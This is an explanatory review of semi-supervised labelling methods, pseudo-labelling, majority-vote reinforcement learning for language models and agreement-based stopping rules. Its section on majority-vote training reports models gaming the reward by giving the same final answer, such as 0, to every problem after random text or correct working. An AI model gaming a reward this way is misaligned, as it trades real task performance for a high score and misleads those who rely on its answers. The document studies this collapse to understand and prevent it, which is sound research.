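With 500 labels, either change alone left the error above 30%, but the two together cut it to 13.7%. The extra human labels mattered less with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, where a random batch already contains about nine human-labelled photographs. Repeating human labels too often was harmful, and the error in the 500-label test rose to 19.4% when at least 64 of every 100 photographs had them. Many methods repeat human labels in this way, but *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (2022) cites Arazo and colleagues' work as the only earlier study its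 authors knew of that examined the effect on pseudo-labelling.

The combination did not work on every network. A different design with about half as many parameters still had an error of 29.5% with 500 labels, because it fitted its wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the human ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the error to 14.1% at a low setting, but a higher setting gave 30.6%. Combining low dropout with random colour changes to the photographs reduced it to 10.9%.

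The training objective included one term that rewards decisive predictions, like the one Grandvalet and Bengio used, and another that keeps the network from putting everything in one class. With 500 labels and both remedies in place, weighting the first term strongly and the second weakly gave an error of 84%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing. The second term assumes that all classes are equally large. In the advert example, where 5% of items are positive, it would push the classifier towards calling half of them positive.

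### Confidence thresholds and the pace of labelling

In *FixMatch* (2020), the network learns to give a heavily altered version of an image the same pseudo-label as the original if that label passes a confidence threshold. *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* points out, as a further protection, that FixMatch divides the loss on the accepted labels by the number of all unlabelled images, including those it rejected. Few labels pass the threshold at first, so pseudo-labels have little influence until the network becomes more confident.

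*Curriculum Labeling* (Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared fixed thresholds with a gradual scheme on CIFAR-10, starting with 4,000 human labels. The gradual scheme used the most confident 20% of the pseudo-labels in the first round, 40% in the second and so on, up to 100% in the fifth. It relabelled everything in each round, so a label accepted early could later change or drop out. The table shows the test error after each round.

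| Round | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.9995 | Gradual scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| 1 | 15.3% | 17.2% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 14.0% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 15.3% | 8.9% |

The 0.9 threshold admitted about 35,000 photographs in the first round, when the classifier was still poor. The 0.9995 threshold admitted only about 13,000, and the number hardly grew, so the classifier had little new to learn from in later rounds. By the fifth round, the gradual scheme was using about 41,000 photographs, close to the 0.9 threshold's 44,000, so its lower error probably came from the order in which it added the labels. Its advantage was much smaller when training used heavily altered images and mixup, with an error of 5.3% compared with 6.2% for a fixed threshold of 0.9.

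### Starting each round with fresh weights

If the next round continues training the same network, a wrong pseudo-label can still affect the weights after it is removed. Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues therefore gave the network new random weights at the start of each round. Continuing from the old weights gave slightly lower error in the first two rounds (9.9% and 8.0%, compared with 10.0% and 8.6% for a fresh start), but after the fifth round the fresh start had the lower error, 5.4% compared with 6.4%. This is consistent with errors building up slowly in the weights, though a single comparison over five rounds is limited evidence.

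*Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (2022), which concerns finding particular points in images, uses fresh weights and splits the unlabelled data in half. The network trains on one half and labels the other, and the halves swap roles in the next round. A network therefore never labels images it has just trained on, for which it would probably repeat the labels it had learned.

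*Neural Networks Against (and For) Self-Training* (2024) records the round in which each pseudo-label entered the training set. It treats labels from later rounds as noisier, because they come from models trained on earlier pseudo-labels, and orders the training data accordingly. With this change, the system could label the entire unlabelled pool, whereas doing so in ordinary self-training caused semantic drift.

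### Checking pseudo-labels against human labels

The methods above reduce the influence of wrong pseudo-labels without finding out which ones are wrong. Pham and colleagues used human labels to correct the labeller itself. Their method has two networks, a teacher that produces pseudo-labels and a student that learns from them. Each cycle has three steps:

1. The teacher labels a batch of images, and the student takes one training step on those labels.
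2. The system measures the updated student's loss on a batch of human-labelled images.
3. The system adjusts the teacher's weights in the direction that would have made this loss lower.

If a pseudo-label makes the student worse on the human-labelled images, the teacher becomes less likely to produce that label again. Pham and colleagues tested this on a two-moons dataset of 2,000 points, only six of which had human labels. In a typical run, ordinary pseudo-labelling misclassified half the points, including some of the six with human labels, while training with the corrected teacher produced a good classifier.

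Pham and colleagues also used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, with human labels for 10% of them. The student was 73.9% accurate, compared with 68.1% for the method they used to help train the teacher. A network trained on all the human labels reached 76.9%. The result comes from a single run, and the student had some final training on the human-labelled images, so the feedback may not explain the whole gain.

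The correction also depends on which examples humans have labelled. If they include no herbal testimonials, a student that learns to label such testimonials negative still does about as well on the human-labelled examples, so the teacher receives little correction.

Xiao and Liu (2024), in *Salutary Labeling with Zero Human Annotation*, applied a similar idea to active learning. For each unlabelled item, their method tries every possible label and estimates how much training on the item with that label would reduce the model's loss on a validation set. It then adds the items with the largest estimated reductions to the training data, each with its best label. After ten rounds of ten items, it beat nine active learning methods that used true labels, on all nine datasets. On a banking dataset it reached 78.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best of those methods and 66.5% for Xiao and Liu's own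 selection method with true labels.

Between 7 and 22 of the 100 added labels differed from the true ones, depending on the dataset, so a false label can sometimes help a model more than a true one. But the method depends on human annotation, despite the paper's title, because it needs true labels for the validation set, which contained a fifth of the data in most tests.

### People label the uncertain items and the model labels the rest

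Active learning and pseudo-labelling select opposite kinds of items, so a system can use both at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) combined them in a system called CEAL, described in *Cost-Effective Active Learning for Deep Image Classification*. In each round, people label the images the network is least certain about, and the network labels those on which its predictions have very low entropy. After training, CEAL erases the pseudo-labels and returns those images to the pool. A wrong pseudo-label must therefore pass the confidence test again to stay in use, although its effect on the weights remains.

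The researchers tested CEAL on photographs of 500 celebrities and on Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects. The table shows how much of the training data people had to label before each method reached a given accuracy.

| Method | Celebrities, 91.5% accuracy | Objects, 73.8% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 99% | 97% |
| Rival active learning method | 81% | 93% |
| CEAL | 63% | 78% |

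They also tested pseudo-labels and uncertainty sampling separately. Using pseudo-labels while people labelled randomly chosen images gave about the same improvement as uncertainty sampling alone, and combining pseudo-labels with uncertainty sampling worked better than either. Even in early rounds, fewer than 3% of the pseudo-labels were wrong on the celebrity photographs and fewer than 5.5% on the objects. These are averages, so the network could still have usually been wrong about a particular celebrity or type of object.

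Many later systems followed CEAL, according to *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023). One of them, which grades prostate cancer in tissue images, sends hard images to experts and pseudo-labels the easy ones. It leaves out easy images with a high training loss, because their pseudo-labels may be wrong.

Elezi and colleagues examined the confident errors in more detail. They first trained an object detector on 2,000 labelled photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 types of object, and people labelled another 1,000 photographs in each of five rounds. Adding pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.99 improved the detection score by 3.7% in the first round and 2.9% in the second. A threshold of 0.9 made the results worse, and 0.5 harmed the whole training process. The table shows the share of pseudo-labels that were correct, meaning the detector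 named the object correctly and put it in roughly the right position.

| Round | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 92.2% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 93.3% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 87.6% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 90.1% | 94.6% | 95.6% |

At 0.99, the share of wrong labels rose from 3.3% to 4.4%, even as the detector improved. This could be a small sign of feedback, or the detector may have become confident about harder objects, since pseudo-labels per photograph rose from 0.58 to 0.81. Elezi and colleagues regard the error rate as roughly constant and conclude that the detector can tolerate it.

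A very strict threshold worked best in Elezi and colleagues' experiment, whereas Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues found that such a threshold could stall the loop. One likely reason for the difference is that people labelled the hard photographs in Elezi and colleagues' system, so the pseudo-labels did not need to cover them. In addition, at least half the images in every training batch had human labels.

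Results for individual object types support using pseudo-labels to limit drift. In the first round, active learning alone did worse than random selection on potted plants and dining tables, but with pseudo-labels added, the detector beat random selection on all 20 types. In each later round, it did worse than random selection on only one or two types, compared with three to five for active learning alone. On MS-COCO, a larger and harder dataset, pseudo-labels raised the score by 3.1% in the first round when the system also chose images for people to label, but brought almost no gain on their own.

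### Labels from a stronger model

In the experiments so far, a classifier mostly trained on labels from itself or a similar network. A stronger model can provide better labels, sometimes better than those written by people. Hwang, Sim and colleagues (2022) tested this on speech recognition at Google in *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label*. Their teacher model had 600 million parameters and could use the whole recording. It produced transcripts for a student with 155 million parameters, which had to transcribe speech as it arrived. On voice searches, the student's word error rate (roughly, the share of words it gets wrong) was 5.1% after training on the teacher's transcripts and 5.9% after training on the original ones. Users also preferred the student trained on the teacher's transcripts, by 30 to 8.

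However, people did not write all of the original transcripts. More than three quarters of the training hours came from YouTube, with labels that Google derived from video transcripts and filtered by confidence. An additional training step also lowered the error of the student trained on the original transcripts to 5.5%. The advantage of the teacher's labels over careful human transcription is therefore less certain than the paper's title suggests. Hwang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the pseudo-labels being more consistent.

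The student improved because the teacher had learned more. In another test, three models with initial error rates of 5.3%, 4.5% and 4.3% trained only on the teacher's labels, and all ended at 4.1%, the teacher's error rate. This resembles the result of Yi and colleagues, in which repeated training converges on the answer the outside verifier favours.

Improvement stopped once models of the same size began to teach each other. The error fell from 4.3% to 4.1% in the first generation and to 4.0% in the second, then stayed there in the third. Hwang and colleagues warn that relying only on pseudo-labels over several generations makes the labels worse, because each teacher may reinforce its own confirmation bias. They suggest keeping a small amount of human-labelled data. The error was 4.0% with 1,000 hours of it, 4.1% with none and 4.2% with 4,000 hours, but these differences are small. People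 also had to supply labels to train the first good teacher.

### Language models as annotators

FutureSearch's *Replacing human data labeling with LLMs in active learning* describes a test of a language model as the labeller for a simple text classifier, which sorted descriptions into 14 categories, such as companies, athletes and films. In each of ten rounds, the classifier selected the 20 texts it was least certain about, and the language model labelled them. The classifier's final accuracy, averaged over ten repeats, was 80.7% with the language model's labels and 80.6% with human ones. The language model agreed with the human labels 96.1% of the time, so about 8 of the 200 labels in each run differed. Labelling the 200 texts cost $0.26.

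FutureSearch tested its own product on one dataset with clearly separated categories. The descriptions come from DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, so the language model had probably seen much of the material before. A harder task might give a different result. The language model stayed fixed, so its labeling mistakes could affect only the classifier's training, but a consistent mistake would do more damage than the occasional disagreements in this test.

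Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, tried to correct a language model's labels. The language model labels every item once. Then, in each of five rounds, a separate classifier trains on the current labels and relabels the whole dataset. After the first round, the classifier is training on its own labels.

To avoid copying the mistakes, the classifier does not treat either set of labels as correct. It uses an estimate of how many true positives each set contains. Let A be the classifier's average loss on the items marked positive if it treats them all as positives, and B the same for the items marked negative. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of true positives in the two sets, the average loss on true positives is

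[(1 − θ₂) × A − (1 − θ₁) × B] / (θ₁ − θ₂)

A similar formula gives the loss on true negatives. Suppose a language model marks 500 of the 10,000 adverts as positive and is right about 300 of them. It also marks the other 9,500 as negative, but 200 of those are actually positive. Then θ₁ is 0.6, θ₂ is about 0.02, and the loss on true positives is about 1.69A − 0.69B. Subtracting 0.69B removes the estimated contribution of the 200 false positives.

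In one version of the method, Asano and colleagues estimated the two shares from only 50 human-labelled examples. They tested it on three difficult tasks: judging the sentiment of posts about COVID-19, identifying patents on green plastics, and predicting how strongly molecules bind to a COVID-19 protein. Accuracy improved over the rounds on all three. For comparison, they had language models criticise and revise their own answers for five rounds. GPT-4o improved slightly on sentiment but got worse on the other two tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 did not improve on any. Far stronger language models have since appeared, and they may not fail in the same way.

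Choosing confident labels was less reliable than this correction. A rival method that accepted only confident predictions did about as well as Asano and colleagues' method on a simpler fake-news task, but it did poorly at detecting Romanian satire and judging whether answers were safe. Training directly on the language model's labels also did poorly on those two tasks.

The formula also implies that the correction will fail if the language model's labels are little better than chance, because θ₁ and θ₂ are then nearly equal and the division magnifies any error in their estimates. Asano and colleagues saw little improvement in one case where the initial accuracy was about 60%, although in another the method worked from about 55%. θ₁ is also hard to estimate for rare categories, because fifty random adverts would include only two or three that the language model had marked positive.

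The method also assumes that the true positives in both sets are alike. This assumption is false if the language model marks all the herbal testimonials as negative. The formula treats the testimonials like the true negatives around them, so further rounds are unlikely to recover them.

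## Experiments with language models trained on their own majority answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. With a majority-vote reward, the system treats the model's most frequent answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it. People supply the questions but no labels, so nothing from outside corrects the model's answers. The classifier experiments, by contrast, usually kept at least a few human labels in the training data.

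### The procedure

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied the idea to maths problems. Each training step is one round of the loop:

1. The system draws 16 problems, and the model writes 32 solutions to each.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution. The most frequent answer to a problem becomes its pseudo-label.
3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
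4. The system adjusts the model's weights to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model answers the next 16 problems.

These experiments use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own output. In maths, the score usually comes from comparing each final answer with a verified one. A majority-vote reward only replaces the verified answer with the model's most common answer, so researchers can run both versions on the same problems and measure how much accuracy falls without verified answers.

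### Why the most frequent answer takes over

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, and the system samples three answers per step and rewards those that match the majority. A wrong answer is rewarded if at least one of the other two is also wrong, which happens 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), while a right answer is rewarded only 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Training therefore makes the model give the wrong answer more often, so that answer is more likely to win the next vote.

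Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives the average push towards the more frequent answer, for three samples, as

p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

where p is that answer's probability. The push acts on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0.048 at p = 0.6, stays positive for any p between 0.5 and 1, and fades as p approaches 1. The table shows what happens if each update adds five times the push to the log-odds.

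| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 91% | 9% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 0.97 |

If a model starts out giving the same wrong answer 60% of the time, training it on its majority answers raises the reward while accuracy falls almost to zero. A right answer that started at 60% would take over in the same way and produce identical rewards. Sampling more answers does not help, because it makes the majority vote more likely to pick the answer the model already prefers. The wrong answer wins 65% of votes with three samples and 87% with 32.

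This argument treats each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one also changes its answers to others. Those side effects can improve the outcome or make it much worse.

### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model from Alibaba, and tested it on competition problems outside the training data. With each of three training sets, the majority-vote reward roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak during training. When the training set was MATH (12,000 problems) or 919 problems from past AIME competitions, training with this reward worked about as well as training on verified answers.

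The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. With majority answers, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final score from training on verified answers, and then fell. Training on verified answers kept improving accuracy over the same period. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

During the collapse on DAPO, the reward jumped and the model's output moved sharply away from the original model's. The model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. A fixed answer always wins the vote, so it earns the full reward without the model solving the problem.

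*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives approximate scores for other runs, read off Shafayat and colleagues' graphs. After training on its own majority answers to MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 43% to 78.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, compared with 78% after training on verified answers. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, rose from 52% to 71% after training on its majority answers to DAPO problems, compared with 86.5% with verified answers.

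### Correct working, wrong answer

A model's final answers can also collapse while its reasoning stays intact. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general model with 3 billion parameters, on 1,024 science questions. Majority-vote training helped at first, but performance collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, the model answered 0 to every question and earned the full reward of 1.0.

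Rahman and colleagues print two of these solutions. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the model correctly calculated that this required 68.4 grams of sugar. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model derived the correct formula. Both solutions then gave 0 as the final answer, so someone who checked only the working would have missed the failure. Two examples cannot establish how often the reasoning stayed correct, but they differ clearly from the random text that Shafayat and colleagues found. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can maximise it by changing only that answer.

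Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every maths problem.

Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested with this reward, only those already specialised in maths made lasting gains. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made them in both maths and science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, got worse at maths even as its reward rose.

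### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. They attribute this to the model soon settling on one answer to each problem, so that all its solutions to a problem earned the same reward and left no differences to learn from. Ding cites a similar finding by He and colleagues, in which training was stable on 128 problems or fewer and collapsed on 512 or more.

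The two-answer argument can't explain why different questions end up with the same answer. Ding therefore adds a shared setting that shifts every question towards one answer. In a language model, this might be a preference for a certain number or answer format. Initially, half the questions lean towards one answer and half towards the other. With N questions, each supplies 1/N of the training signal, so the preference on each question strengthens at a rate proportional to 1/N. All the questions contribute to the shared setting, so its growth rate does not depend on N.

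With few questions, the individual answers become fixed before the shared shift is large enough to change them. With many, the shift has time to take over. In Ding's simulations, this happens when the number of questions exceeds about

2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096 / starting push))

where λ is the strength of the shared setting and 0.096 is the largest value the push can take. The formula applies when the favoured answers start below 79%. If λ is 0.1 and every question starts at 60/40, the limit is about 375 questions. At 70/30 it is about 1,900, so a more confident model can train safely on more questions. In simulations above the limit, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of random guessing.

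Ding also trained a small network to compare sums of digits. The network never collapsed when its design ruled out a shared shift, and it began to collapse again when Ding added one. This is good evidence that a shared shift can cause collapse, but the theory poorly predicted which runs were safe. One version of the network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though the theory predicted almost no risk. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

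### When wrong votes cancel out

Because a model uses the same weights for every question, training on other questions can limit the effect of a wrong label. Wilson and colleagues measured how much each question contributes to an update in three Qwen and Llama models. With 64 or more questions in a batch, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the model's answers to a question were split 60/40, that split would therefore change mostly because of what the model learned from other questions.

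Wilson and colleagues tested whether wrong votes misdirect training by comparing two possible updates based on the same sampled answers, one using majority labels and the other verified labels. They measured the cosine similarity between the two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and negative if they are opposed. It averaged only 0.5 to 0.6 for single questions, but the estimates for very large batches ranged from 0.997 to 1.013 across five models, with values above 1 reflecting sampling error. They also examined 76 questions with a wrong majority in the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, and the majority-label update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

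The explanation is that correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction, while wrong ones push in many unrelated directions and largely cancel out. If the push from each error is about as large as the push from a correct label, the misdirected part of the update has a relative size R given by

R² = ε × [1 + (εB − 1) × a] / [1 + (B − 1) × g]

where ε is the share of wrong labels, B is the number of questions, and a and g are the average alignments among the errors and among the correct pushes. Suppose 40% of labels are wrong and g is 0.02, close to the 0.022 that Wilson and colleagues measured on questions with a correct majority. If the errors are unrelated, so that a is 0, R falls from 0.26 with 256 questions to 0.09 with 2,560. If a is also 0.02, R falls only from 0.45 to 0.41, and no batch size can bring it below 0.40.

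Wilson and colleagues corrupted verified rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. They reversed some at random, and they reversed about the same share using a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. The table shows how similar the updates from the corrupted rewards were to the uncorrupted update.

| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By length |
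|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30% of the rewards were reversed based on length, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Random reversals made the update noisier and smaller but did not change its direction. Rahman and colleagues' work on faulty labels fits this result. They replaced some true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer to the same question. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, but Llama models did worse once half were wrong.

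Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps of 256 questions, once with each kind of reward. By step 20, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from verified answers. The gap was wider for the most frequent of 64 answers, which went from 74.7% correct to 77.2% with majority votes and 84.5% with verified answers. Much of the gain from majority votes therefore came from the model more often giving the answer that was already most common.

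By step 20, the majority answer had become correct on 13 (about 20%) of the 66 hard test problems that the original model usually got wrong. Repeated sampling alone would produce this change on about 7%. These problems were not in the training set, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail when many questions share the same error, as in subjects with widespread misconceptions or when a model is trained repeatedly on the same questions until their errors add up.

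### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how long the researchers trained their models. Wilson and colleagues' run covered about 6,700 questions, similar to the 6,400 to 9,600 that Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen when its accuracy peaked on DAPO. But Wilson and colleagues updated the weights only twice per step, or 52 times in all, compared with at least 400 times in the other experiment. Their run may have ended too early for a collapse.

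The run with majority answers also showed some warning signs. The gap between reward and accuracy on the training questions grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 in the run with verified answers. The errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. This is compatible with Ding's account, in which a shared shift starts very small and grows over many updates. However, none of these experiments tracked such a shift in a language model through to collapse.

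Rahman and colleagues' science run resembles the second case in which Wilson and colleagues expect failure. At 64 questions per step, the model had trained on its set of 1,024 questions about 31 times by step 500.

Researchers disagree about how to choose questions. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied ones, so that errors stay unrelated. Ding and Shafayat and colleagues associate larger collections of questions with collapse. Small collections may be stable only because the model settles on its answers early, including wrong ones, and then stops learning. Varying the number of questions and the number of passes separately, on one model, would help resolve the disagreement.

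Findings on whether to update the labels during training are also mixed. Shafayat and colleagues took all their labels from the original model before training began, which kept training stable and gave accuracy similar to that from continually updated labels. Wilson and colleagues found that the original model's labels were less useful than current ones at step 20. The original model's votes were correct on 33% of questions, almost as many as the current model's 35%, but they delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current votes. Fixed labels may therefore slow learning, but they do not change if the model drifts towards a single shared answer, which matters more in a long training run.

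### Exploration and its limits

Exploration covers any part of training that keeps probability spread over many answers, such as a bonus for rare ones. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed how strong it must be when a model trains on a single question. In their simplest case, the reward is the chance that another sample agrees, and exploration pulls the probabilities towards an even spread. For a question with ten possible answers, there are three outcomes:

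- If the weight on exploration is below 0.1, one answer ends up dominating.
- If it is between 0.1 and 0.28, the result depends on the starting probabilities. An answer that starts at 30%, with the other nine equally likely, will dominate unless the weight is above 0.23.
- If it is above 0.28, the probabilities always spread out.

For a majority-vote reward with 16 samples, the two boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77, so a setting that works with one reward can fail with another. Some training methods rescale the rewards for each question, and a bonus added after rescaling must be two to three times larger than one added before it to prevent collapse.

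Exploration that treats all answers alike cannot change which one is ahead. In the 60/40 example, it can stop the right answer from disappearing, but the wrong answer still wins the vote. Hwang and Hwang saw the resulting trade-off when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. A bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was correct, but it lowered the accuracy of single answers. The bonus is therefore useful mainly if a person or another program can pick out the correct answer.

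### Fixes with and without outside information

Other fixes also use only the model's own output. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO problems where the original model's answers agreed most. This delayed collapse and gave accuracy comparable to training on verified answers for the full set. Zhang and colleagues rewarded solutions whose intermediate steps point consistently to their own final answer. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 51.2%, compared with 51.8% when trained on verified answers.

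*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) addresses collapse, in which a model gives the same answer to everything. Its method blocks weight changes that come through the text of the final answer, so the reward acts only on the reasoning. The paper proves that this removes the collapse in its theoretical model. Ding gave the small digit network a bonus for keeping its answers balanced across questions. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but it settled on another pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

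These methods can slow or prevent one kind of collapse, but they add no new evidence about which answers are right. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence.

Even a little outside information can help. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and used it to decide when to stop training. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was close to its peak. Rahman and colleagues used more outside information, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with correct answers before starting reinforcement learning. The model then improved under a majority-vote reward, although the standard instruction-trained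 version had not.

*JURY-RL* (2026) uses the majority vote to propose an answer and a formal proof check to decide whether to reward it. When the check could not confirm the majority answer, rewarding it anyway gave worse results than majority voting with no proof check, which the paper attributes to the model reinforcing agreement on wrong answers. Giving no reward in those cases scored 4.8 percentage points higher on average, but the model learned nothing from those questions.

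## Agreement as a signal to stop: what it measures and how it has been tested

Anyone running a labelling loop has to decide when further labels are no longer worth collecting. Active learning is meant to avoid producing the large set of true labels that would settle this, so many stopping rules rely on agreement instead, either between successive models or between the model and people. This is risky because, in the majority-vote experiments, some models' answers agreed with each other more and more as they got worse.

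### From agreement rates to error rates

Suppose two labellers each get 10% of yes/no questions wrong and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on 100% of questions but are no more accurate. Agreement depends on how much their mistakes overlap as well as how many they make.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, put this into an equation:

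agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2 × e₁₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and e₁₂ is the share of items that both labellers get wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated, e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂, and the equation becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁) × (1 − 2e₂)

Adding a third labeller makes it possible to solve for each labeller's error rate, because there are now three equations with three unknowns instead of one equation with two. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the left-hand sides of the equations. If e is A's error rate, multiplying the two equations that involve A and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so e is 10%. The same steps give 20% for B and 30% for C. The calculation needs no true labels, but it assumes that each labeller is right more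 than half the time.

The formula can give badly wrong error rates when mistakes overlap. Suppose A and B are successive versions of a model that mislabel the same 20% of items, and C is a reviewer who makes no mistakes. A and B agree on everything, and each agrees with C on 80% of items. The formula then gives A and B an error rate of 0% and C an error rate of 20%.

Such overlap is hard to avoid in a self-labelling loop. Each new model trains on much the same examples as its predecessor, and pseudo-labels pass on the predecessor's mistakes directly. Co-training has the same problem because each classifier learns from the other's labels.

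Classifiers can make the same mistakes even when they are designed to use different evidence. Platanios and colleagues examined four classifiers from NELL, the web-reading system, that decided whether a phrase belonged to a category such as "river". One used the phrase's spelling, and the others used the adjectives, verbs or phrases found near it. On average, the rate of shared mistakes differed from the rate expected under independence by about eight times that expected rate. When the researchers assumed that three of the classifiers made errors independently, their estimated error rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and some estimates fell outside the possible range.

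A second method selected the error rates that fit the observed agreement with the least overlap between errors. With all four classifiers, it was off by 0.5 points, and it ranked them correctly in all 15 categories. It would still fail in the example of the perfect reviewer, because attributing every disagreement to the reviewer implies no overlap.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, accepts the agreement equation but rejects the solution for independent classifiers because it treats the joint error rate as the product of the individual error rates. One problem is that error rates usually differ between categories. In the advert example, where 5% of items are positive, suppose two classifiers each miss a random half of the positives and never flag a negative. Each has an error rate of 2.5%, so the product is 0.06%, but both are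 wrong on 1.25% of adverts.

Corrada-Emmanuel's method estimates a separate accuracy for each category from the eight possible combinations of votes by three classifiers. It still has difficulty with even small correlations between the classifiers' errors. When the errors are strongly correlated, it sometimes returns impossible values, which at least warn the user. Treating the majority vote as the truth always gives plausible values, so the user never gets a warning.

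### Agreement between successive models

A widely used rule, stabilizing predictions, dates from 2009. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2014), in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, describe three steps:

1. Draw a stop set of 2,000 unlabelled items at random.
2. After each round, let the new model and the previous one label the stop set, and calculate Cohen's kappa between them.
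3. Stop when the average kappa over the last three pairs of successive models reaches 0.99.

Bloodgood and Grothendieck (2015), in *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions*, state the last step more strictly, as three consecutive kappas above 0.99. Both versions guard against stopping because two models happened to match once. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker chose kappa because the right cut-off for plain percentage agreement varied between datasets. The stop set needs no labels, so it can be large.

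Researchers usually test stopping rules on data that people have already labelled. They hide the labels and reveal each one when the algorithm selects that item. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker did this for 11 tasks, including spam detection, sorting news articles and finding protein names in biomedical text. They scored the models by F-measure, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are positive) with recall (the share of positives found). The table gives averages over the 11 tasks, with F-measure on a scale of 0 to 100.

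| When the loop stops | Labels used | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions stabilise | 2,152 | 81.7 |
| Confidence levels off | 2,301 | 78.5 |
| No unlabelled item lies close to the boundary | 4,477 | 80.9 |
| The model is accurate on new batches and its predictions stop changing | 6,655 | 82.3 |
| Confidence falls three times in a row | 21,294 | 62.3 |
| People have labelled everything | 28,509 | 81.3 |

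Stopping when predictions stabilized saved 92% of the labels with no loss in the average score, though results for single tasks varied more. For DNA names, the rule stopped after 4,020 of 67,220 labels, and the model scored 82.4, compared with 84.3 using every label. For newsgroup posts, the score was six points higher than with every label, since active learning sometimes produces a better model from fewer examples.

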